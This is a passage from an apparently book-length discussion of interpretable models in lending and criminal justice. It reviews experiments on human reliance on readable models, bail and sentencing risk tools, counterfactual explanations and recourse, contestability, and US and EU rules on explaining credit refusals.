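*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) compared people who had a readable model with people who didn't, which the pneumonia project had not done. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and, in almost every case, the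 same predictions.

In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in Lipton's terms they could simulate it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model as a black box. They would have done better to follow it, because the model alone was more accurate than people were after adjusting its predictions.

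The experiment included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than one of the same size with a single bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the mistake |
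|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Less without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who could simulate the model may also have anchored on its high price because they had just worked it out themselves. The fourth experiment supports the first explanation. It left out the guessing step, and the effect remained until a warning drew attention to the rooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices.

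The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the readable two-feature model as for the eight-feature black box.

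These participants were not property experts, and their pay did not depend on how well they did. A judge or loan officer has more training and more at stake. The experiments are still evidence against the assumption that someone who understands how a model works will notice when it goes wrong.

### Loan officers and over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong. Many researchers have tested whether explanations reduce it, mostly with explanations that show how much each feature mattered. Cau (2025) describes the evidence on both over-reliance and accuracy as inconclusive, and adds that studies rarely measure people's mental effort. That is a serious omission if too much information was the problem in the apartment experiments.

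People may also prefer not to see an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI system that predicted default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when the researchers presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have helped them combine the prediction with information only they had.

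The first result supports the premise, because people who saw an objectionable pattern acted on it. The others are a problem for any lender that makes explanations optional and pays its staff by results. A short scorecard on the same screen as the score would be harder to avoid than an explanation behind a button, though the experiment didn't test this.

Loan officers can improve on a model's recommendations. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that lends to small businesses. Its officers added more profit beyond what the AI recommendations achieved when decisions used more soft information, such as impressions that are hard to record as numbers. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI system's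 recommendations. Both results support keeping a person involved, but that doesn't require a transparent model, since a lender could also encourage its staff to question a black box.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Courts have used readable models for years. Almost all the risk tools in US criminal justice are checklists that add up points, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2019). Their paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studies one that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet with facts such as age, employment and previous convictions. If the total is below a cut-off, the cover page recommends an alternative to jail or prison, or a shorter jail term in place of prison. The judge can find the exact score inside the worksheet and may ignore the recommendation.

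The recommendation affected sentences. People just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative to jail or prison got one. Overall imprisonment stayed the same, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

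Age was part of the reason. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get higher scores, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed it completely. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) find that following the tool strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

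Judges who departed from the score in this way weren't necessarily making a mistake. They may have accepted that a 20-year-old was likely to reoffend and still thought the person less to blame. That would fit the premise that people can combine a score with other considerations. But judges were lenient to young people long before the tool existed, and they could see a defendant's age without reading a worksheet, so it isn't clear that the tool's readability helped.

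### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's tool for bail decisions was just as simple. *Who decides?* (Camner McKay, 2025) reproduces its twelve questions, with the points for each. A pending case adds 7 points, a previous misdemeanour conviction 2, a history of drug or alcohol abuse 2, the lack of a verified local address for the past year 2, and the lack of a verified means of support 1. Someone with all five has 14 points, the lowest score that counts as high risk. If the officer had recorded the missing address by mistake, the correct score would be 12, which is moderate risk.

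A judge with the completed form could find that error. But Kentucky's judges usually decided within minutes, after a phone call in which an officer gave them the risk level but not the points. Those judges couldn't check the score, even though the scorecard was simple enough for anyone to add up.

In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The formula for the risk score didn't change, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. The paper compares how decisions changed on either side of the boundary between 13 and 14 points. It then adjusts for the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which they had previously done in about 80% of cases. The recommendation alone made release without money bail 30% to 40% more common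 for people near the boundary.

The tool was equally readable before and after the law, so readability can't explain the change. Albright argues that judges expect blame if they release someone who then commits a crime, and that a recommendation lets them share it with the legislature. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac similarly suggest that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient from blame.

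In slides on the Kentucky research, Albright reports that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk tool more rigorously. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risks that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court made the tool available in a randomly chosen half of first hearings.

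*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that the tool had little overall effect on decisions in early data. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data on 1,891 cases to examine whether the tool made decisions more accurate. It counted both false positives (cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it) and false negatives.

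Nobody can observe a false positive directly, because once a person has to post bail, nobody can see how they would have behaved without it. Random assignment means that both halves should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble. If judges with the tool release 10 more of these people per 1,000 without cash bail, they must be making 10 fewer false positives. The researchers can measure this difference between the two halves without knowing the total number of mistakes in either.

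Judges disagreed with the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in 25% when they had. Seeing it didn't significantly improve their accuracy or make them better at knowing when to override it. The judges evidently knew something useful that the tool lacked. Following its recommendation every time would have been less accurate than leaving decisions to them, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

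The final results were similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports modest changes in decisions. For example, among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%. But across all cases, 28% of those with the tool involved a new crime, compared with 27% of those without it, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

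Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores distinguished poorly between people of different risk, and cash bail seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. The second could explain why crime didn't fall, but not why decisions were no more accurate in the interim data, because Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure depends on whether judges required bail from the right people, regardless of whether bail changed their behaviour. The weak scores are therefore the more likely reason that accuracy didn't improve.

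*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The field studies are good evidence that giving judges a simple, published scoring tool isn't enough to improve outcomes, but they are weak evidence about transparency itself. Each study compared decisions made with and without a tool or recommendation. None compared a readable tool with an unreadable one, so we don't know whether an equally weak black box would have done worse.

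### Developers and officials

The claim that people decide better with a transparent model is better supported for the developer who inspects a model before release than for the official who uses it every day. The apartment experiments include an example of each. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments their model would misprice because they had read its weights and seen how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. Participants who saw the same weights were worse at noticing these errors than participants who saw none.

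A developer can spend days on one of the model's curves, ask a doctor or loan officer about it, and correct it for every future case. An official has only minutes, sees one case at a time, and usually can't change the model. Because most cases are ordinary, checking the arithmetic rarely finds a problem. The official may also have reasons to follow or ignore the model that are unrelated to how well it predicts.

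The evidence about developers is mainly examples and doesn't show how often developers would have found the same faults with post-hoc explanations. The case for officials assumes in part that people can spot a wrong input, which the studies hardly test. The three-bathroom apartment was unusual, but its details were correct. Checking that a recorded arrest belongs to the right person is a different task, and a short form with the points beside each answer might well make it easier.

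Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before they see the model's, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. A lender could do the first two with any model. The third is risky because participants in the loan experiment avoided explanations when they had money at stake. A court with a points-based tool could test readability by giving some judges the completed worksheet and others only the risk level, then counting how many known errors each group catches.

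## Using an explanation to change or contest a decision

When a loan officer or judge misses a mistake, the person affected may be the only one who can catch it. If there was no mistake, that person may still want to know how to get a better decision next time. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that counterfactual explanations can help with both. For example, a lender might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000 and everything else had been the same.

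### Finding the smallest change

To find a counterfactual, a computer keeps the trained model fixed and searches for altered data *x*′ that minimise

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the person's real data, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered data *x*′, *y*′ is the desired output, and *d* measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the desired output. The computer repeats the search with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to *y*′.

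In the loan example, suppose the desired risk is 10% and each mark removed counts as a distance of 1. If λ is 10, leaving the data alone gives a total of 10 × 0.25², or about 0.6, while removing one mark gives a total of 1, so the search changes nothing. If λ is 20, the total for leaving the data alone rises to 1.25, and removing one mark gives the lowest total.

In the formula, removing either of the two marks lowers the risk from 35% to 10%. But the applicant can pay off the card and can't undo a late payment, so software that gives advice needs data on which features people can change. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, since the smallest change isn't always the most useful.

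The measure of distance also matters. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a simple measure of distance, one student would have needed an impossible grade-point average of 8.4. They got sensible answers by dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies, using the median absolute deviation. (This needs adjusting for yes-or-no features, because the deviation is zero whenever more than half of people have the same answer.)

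In one example, the counterfactuals for both Black students included being white, which revealed that the network used race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the network ignored race, because it describes only one way to change the output.

### Advice that stops working

Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a better decision in the future. Someone who asks for recourse accepts the decision as correct and tries to change the facts behind it. But a change that improves the score may not reduce the real risk. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) calls a better decision "acceptance" and a better underlying state "improvement". *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that paying off debt can achieve both. Opening credit card accounts just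 to raise a score achieves only acceptance.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains how such advice can become less effective when people follow it. Suppose that 1,000 people with several cards default at a rate of 5%, and 1,000 people with one card default at 15%. A lender's model learns to favour people with several cards, so 500 people with one card are advised to open more and do so, but they become no more likely to repay. The default rate among people with several cards rises to 125 in 1,500, or 8.3%. When the lender retrains the model, extra cards count for less, so opening them helps applicants less. The people who had several cards all along also get worse scores, though nothing about them has changed.

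König and colleagues would recommend only actions that make applicants more likely to repay, which requires knowing what causes people to repay. Avasarala and colleagues look for a model that stays the same when people follow its advice and the lender retrains it. They prove that repeated retraining leads to such a model if people don't respond too strongly. Their proof assumes a linear model and a known diagram of causes. Under these assumptions, the best action is the same for every applicant, which is not much like real advice.

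Competition can make advice fail even if the model never changes. Suppose a lender has money for 100 loans, and the riskiest person it approves has a predicted risk of 12%. It tells 30 refused applicants to reduce their risk to 12%, and they all do. Now 130 people qualify for 100 loans, so 30 must miss out. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) proposes accounting for this effect when choosing who receives advice and what score they should aim for. In experiments, setting a personal target for each applicant could make the advice more reliable, but following it took more effort.

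Lenders also update their models for other reasons. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) cites the view that lenders should guarantee recourse even if the model changes. Wachter and colleagues suggest freezing the model for each applicant, or promising the loan by contract if the applicant makes the change within a set time. Such a promise would give the refused applicant a good reason to pay off the card. But the lender would take on some risk, since the applicant might pay off the card and lose their job in the same month.

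### When a refusal is wrong

Contestability is a person's ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it reversed. Suppose the late payment on the applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name. Advice to pay off the card won't reveal the error. The other counterfactual, that the lender would have approved someone with no late payment, is useless as advice but identifies the entry to dispute.

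*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines two ways for a decision to be correct. A normatively correct lending decision approves an applicant who will repay or refuses one who won't. An epistemically correct decision is the one the lender would reach by applying its cut-off to the true probability of repayment for someone with the applicant's features.

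If people with both marks really have a 35% risk of default, refusing all of them is epistemically correct under a 20% cut-off. But 65 of every 100 would have repaid, so refusing those 65 is normatively incorrect, although nobody can tell who they are at the time.

The actual decision may not even be epistemically correct, because the model may estimate the probability badly or use wrong data. Freiesleben and colleagues rank four claims that a person might make, from strongest to weakest:

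| Level | What is wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match whether this person would repay | Relevant facts the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't match the true risk for someone with these features | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for someone with similar features | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
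| Somewhere inaccuracy | The predicted probability is wrong for someone with similar features | LIME weights that conflict with a sound rule of thumb |

An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives similar people the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that conflicts between explanations and rules of thumb can establish only the two weakest claims.

In one example, a decision tree refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for slightly more money shouldn't turn a refusal into an approval, so one of the two decisions is probably wrong, but it could be the approval. The tree was also a poor model, correct for 68% of test cases when approving everyone would have been correct for 70%.

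A simplified version of one of their proofs shows why the refusal may be right. Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than a 50% predicted chance of repaying, and its model predicts double the true chance for anyone whose true chance is below 50%. Someone with a true chance of 20% gets a prediction of 40%, and the lender correctly refuses. Someone with a true chance of 26% gets a prediction of 52%, and the lender wrongly approves. The first person might appeal after a counterfactual showed how close they came to approval, even though the refusal was correct.

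LIME provides even weaker evidence. It might show that the predicted chance of repaying falls as income rises, even though every similar applicant still gets the correct decision. The rule of thumb can also be wrong, because a lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old who is otherwise identical.

### Evidence for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal: disagreement among equally good models, wrong data and neglected facts.

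A lender could look for disagreement by training ten models in the same way, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and running them all on the applicant. These models form a Rashomon set, though Freiesleben and colleagues define the set by how the lender selects its models as well as by their error. If seven models refuse and three approve, at least three of the ten must be wrong about this applicant, whichever decision is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this minimum share, here three in ten, as an estimate of the lowest possible chance that the decision is epistemically incorrect.

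This is a good reason to review the case but a weak one for approving the loan. The 30% is the chance of error for a model picked at random. It doesn't show that the lender's refusal was an error, and most of the models agree with the refusal. Even if all ten agreed, the decision could still be wrong, since they learned from the same records and may make the same mistake.

Applicants have a much stronger case when the data are wrong. If the late payment isn't theirs, correcting the record gives a risk of 10%, and the lender's own model approves the loan. The lender could object only by questioning its model. To make this case, applicants need to see the data the lender used and run the model with corrected values, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access.

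A neglected fact is something true and relevant that the model doesn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decisions should rest on all available evidence. They offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, but this claim is true for a 50% cut-off and not for every cut-off.

For example, suppose 100 applicants each have a 19% risk of default. A lender with a 20% cut-off approves them all, and 19 default. The lender then learns a new fact that separates them into 50 people with a 16% risk and 50 with a 22% risk, so it refuses the second group. Its mistakes rise from 19 to 47, made up of 8 defaults and 39 refusals of people who would have repaid. If a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, the total cost still falls, from the equivalent of 76 lost customers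 to 71. Extra evidence therefore helps the lender on average, but it can leave more people who would have repaid without a loan.

Neglected facts are also hard to use. The lender has no model that includes the job contract, so the applicant has to argue that the contract lowers the risk enough to change the decision, and the two sides end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues think such facts matter most when the model predicts poorly or is very uncertain about the person. They add that European data protection law arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence.

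### Reviewing a decision and reversing it

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also doubt that counterfactuals are enough, but they set a lower standard. They consider a decision contestable if the person has enough information to trigger a review, even if not enough to overturn the decision.

By this standard, a single counterfactual can sometimes be enough. If a company would have interviewed a rejected applicant had the applicant been white, that alone is a reason to demand a review. Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside to focus on whether decisions meet the lender's own aims, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

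The right counterfactual can be hard to get. People who want a different decision need to know which features they can change, but the features that expose discrimination, such as race and age, are mostly ones they can't. A company may also prefer to give explanations that don't help anyone challenge it. Even an honest company would have many counterfactuals to check, because a model might favour white men without favouring white people or men in general. With ten protected characteristics, each with two values, there are 1,023 combinations to change.

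Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about that ratio would expose the mistake, but the bank might supply one about a different factor. Showing the applicant the record would be easier.

Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, with help from case workers who know the system. They limit the number because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. With a limit, however, a person could run out of queries before finding the problem.

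### What a readable model adds

An interpretable model solves some of these problems. Anyone with the published scorecard and their own data can test as many changes as they like. In the loan scorecard, removing the false late payment reduces the deduction from 68 points to 22, well within the 45 that the cut-off allows. The lender can't choose which counterfactuals to reveal, and an applicant can see whether race is one of the features, though others such as postcode might still stand in for it.

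Equally good models can give different results, as with the CORELS rule lists from Broward County, but a person can't tell from reading one model whether the others would differ. The lender or court would have to train the other models and report the results.

A scorecard shows which facts it leaves out, but not how much they should count. Reading the model also doesn't prove that it is right. Freiesleben and colleagues took their anchor directly from a decision tree with only three levels of questions. The tree refused applicants who wanted long loans and had a poor checking account status, which conflicted with the rule of thumb that applicants with good savings should get such loans. The explanation was completely faithful to the tree, but the conflict showed only that there was an error somewhere nearby.

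### Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a moral right to explanation because they need it for "informed self-advocacy". This is the ability to tell decision-makers about one's interests, adapt to their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes. People have a strong interest in this ability when they can't avoid an institution that has power over them. For that interest to support a right, explanations must also protect it better than the alternatives do, without imposing too great a burden.

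One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skill service jobs that used personality tests. Every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer in the family. Vredenburgh concludes that evidence of a bad score isn't enough, and that people also need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant.

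Explaining every decision in detail would be expensive, and many people wouldn't understand the explanations. So Vredenburgh asks for the general rules, the reasons for them, and what usually causes people to meet the rules, along with free help from experts. Knowing the general rules can be enough to expose a mistake. An Australian system for detecting welfare fraud calculated debts as if people earned their annual income evenly through the year, so it wrongly listed seasonal workers as owing money. Once the public knew the method, people could correct these mistakes without an individual explanation.

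General rules are less useful for recourse. "Late payments and high card balances increase your risk" is true of the loan model, but it doesn't tell a refused applicant that paying off the card would be enough. Vredenburgh allows lenders to keep a complex model and explain it with simpler rules, a practice Rudin warns against. But when a decision imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, Vredenburgh's right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply. A court could therefore have to give up a black box even if it were more accurate.

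Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, because explanations are unnecessary, impossible to provide, or not the best way to secure what people need. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjust decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right.

Showing applicants their records would catch more data errors than explaining the model would, which supports Karlan and Kugelberg's view. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a person may have to check tens of thousands of items. If an explanation shows that the refusal depended on one late payment, the applicant can check that item first.

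## What lenders must tell refused applicants

Lenders in the United States and the European Union have a legal duty to explain refusals. US lenders must give a short list of reasons. In the EU, applicants can get a fuller explanation and a chance to contest the decision, but they usually have to ask.

### The US adverse action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law from the 1970s, requires a lender to send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit or worsens its terms. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, the lender must send the notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. It isn't enough to say that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards or that their score was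 too low.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it considered or scored. The lender must list a principal reason even if it looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable on its own. The commentary also discourages giving more than four reasons and allows several ways of calculating which factors lowered a score most.

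If the lender relied on a credit report, a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report and to disclose any credit score it used. The lender must also tell applicants that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. These rights are the most useful part of the notice for someone whose report contains another person's late payment.

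In the loan example, the central part of the notice could read:

> We cannot approve your application. The principal reasons are a late payment on your credit record and a high balance on your credit card.

This is accurate. LIME and SHAP gave the two marks equal points under every setting tried earlier, so a lender using either method would list both. But the notice leaves out most of what the applicant would want to know:

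| Question | Answer in the loan example | Does the notice include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts counted against the applicant? | The late payment and the card balance | Yes |
| Would either fact alone have led to a refusal? | No | No |
| What change would have led to approval? | A low card balance, or no late payment | No |
| How close was the decision? | A risk of 35% against a cut-off of 20% | No |
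| Did the late payment count for more because of the card balance? | Yes, 25 percentage points instead of 5 | No |

An applicant could easily conclude that both problems need fixing and give up on a loan they could get by paying off the card. Regulation B lets the lender add that it would have approved someone with a low balance, but doesn't require it to.

### The circulars on complex models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In the first, from 2022, it rejected the excuse that a model is too complicated for the lender to identify its reasons for refusing an applicant. It also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders had to be able to check their accuracy, which might not be possible with less interpretable models. This was close to Rudin's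 second premise, but the CFPB did not tell lenders to use interpretable models.

The second circular, from 2023, was about the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample form. The CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason if it wasn't the real one. For example, if a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. Lenders that use unusual data are the most likely to make this mistake, because nobody wrote the checklist with such data in mind.

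The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. A lender that can't identify its principal reasons still can't write a lawful notice. But lenders and applicants have lost a clear public statement from the regulator about complex models, including the warning about post-hoc explanations. Applicants can still sue under the Act, but someone who receives a plausible list of reasons will rarely have reason to suspect it is wrong.

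The CFPB has since changed Regulation B itself. According to its summary, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, changes the provisions on disparate impact (policies that harm one group more than others, even without any intention to discriminate), on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The summary doesn't list any change to notices. Two groups challenged the rule in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October, Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from an organisation representing the plaintiffs. The groups object to the same three changes, so the duty to send notices doesn't depend on the outcome.

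The rule could still make a notice less useful. Suppose a notice reveals that a model penalises something much more common in one ethnic group than in others. Regulation B used to support the argument that this effect is unlawful unless the lender has a legitimate business reason for the policy, but the new rule removes that support. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation of the Act.

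### The dispute over the GDPR

In the EU, a right to explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

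Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR allows people to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these automated decisions, as well as the decisions' significance and likely consequences. Only recital 71, which is part of the GDPR's introduction and isn't binding by itself, mentions an explanation of an individual decision. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions it covers.

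Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not, and that companies only had to provide general information about how a system worked. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights. The refused applicant might learn under the first reading that the lender considers payment history and card balances, but the second would require the lender to tell them enough about their own refusal to challenge it.

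### A score can be a decision

The first major ruling on credit scores, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) from the EU's highest court, the CJEU, was about who has to provide this information. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will meet their payment commitments and supplies them to lenders. A woman called OQ in the case could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to delete entries she considered wrong.

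SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

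The CJEU decided that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 has three conditions, and the court found that SCHUFA's scoring met them all. First, there has to be a decision, which the court interpreted broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. Second, the decision has to be based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. Third, the decision has to affect the person significantly, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases.

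The court also worried that a gap in the law could leave applicants without an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The bank would not be able to explain it either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The same reasoning applies when a bank employee simply follows the score. A case note, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, points out that an employee made the final decision to refuse OQ's loan. The score still fell under Article 22. But an agency might avoid the article if lenders give real weight to other facts, such as income, and often approve people with low scores. The judgment doesn't specify how often they must do so.

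Where Article 22 applies, an agency needs one of the three legal justifications to calculate such scores. The CJEU described the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided a valid justification, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

### What counts as meaningful information

The second ruling was about the content of the explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the case, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

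An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing the decision thought the agency had already done enough. CK went to court in Vienna, where a court-appointed expert listed what she would need to know. The list included her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which everyone got the same value. To let her check the information, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

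For a scorecard, most of this would fit on one page. The expert's ranges are the bins, and the values are the points.

The CJEU settled the old dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) by recognising a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of its result. The court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people can't properly contest a decision, or give their point of view on it, if they don't understand the reasons for it.

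The company has to explain, concisely and clearly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied". The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and easy to understand. But a company can't avoid the duty because its model is complicated.

The court suggested one kind of explanation that might be enough. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the loan example, the lender might write:

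> We used your payment history and your credit card balance. We would have approved your application if your card balance had been low or your record had shown no late payments.

Unlike the US notice, this explanation tells the applicant that either change would have been enough, and the lender can check that by running the model twice, once with each change. SHAP points would be riskier because applicants could make the subtraction mistake described earlier. "We gave both facts equal weight" would be true but no more helpful than what Dun & Bradstreet told CK.

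The judgment leaves some questions open. The CJEU said that the Vienna court *could* accept information about how different data would have changed the result, so a lender can't assume that one counterfactual will always be enough. If a model uses hundreds of features, it isn't clear which changes the lender has to describe. The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful, but the court didn't set a test for faithfulness. It also didn't give people a general right to see other people's scores for comparison. A different part of Article 15 lets people check whether their own data are correct.

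### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK any more. The CJEU held that a company can't decide this for itself. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant can see.

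Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because access and secrecy must be weighed case by case. Protecting a secret also can't justify withholding all information.

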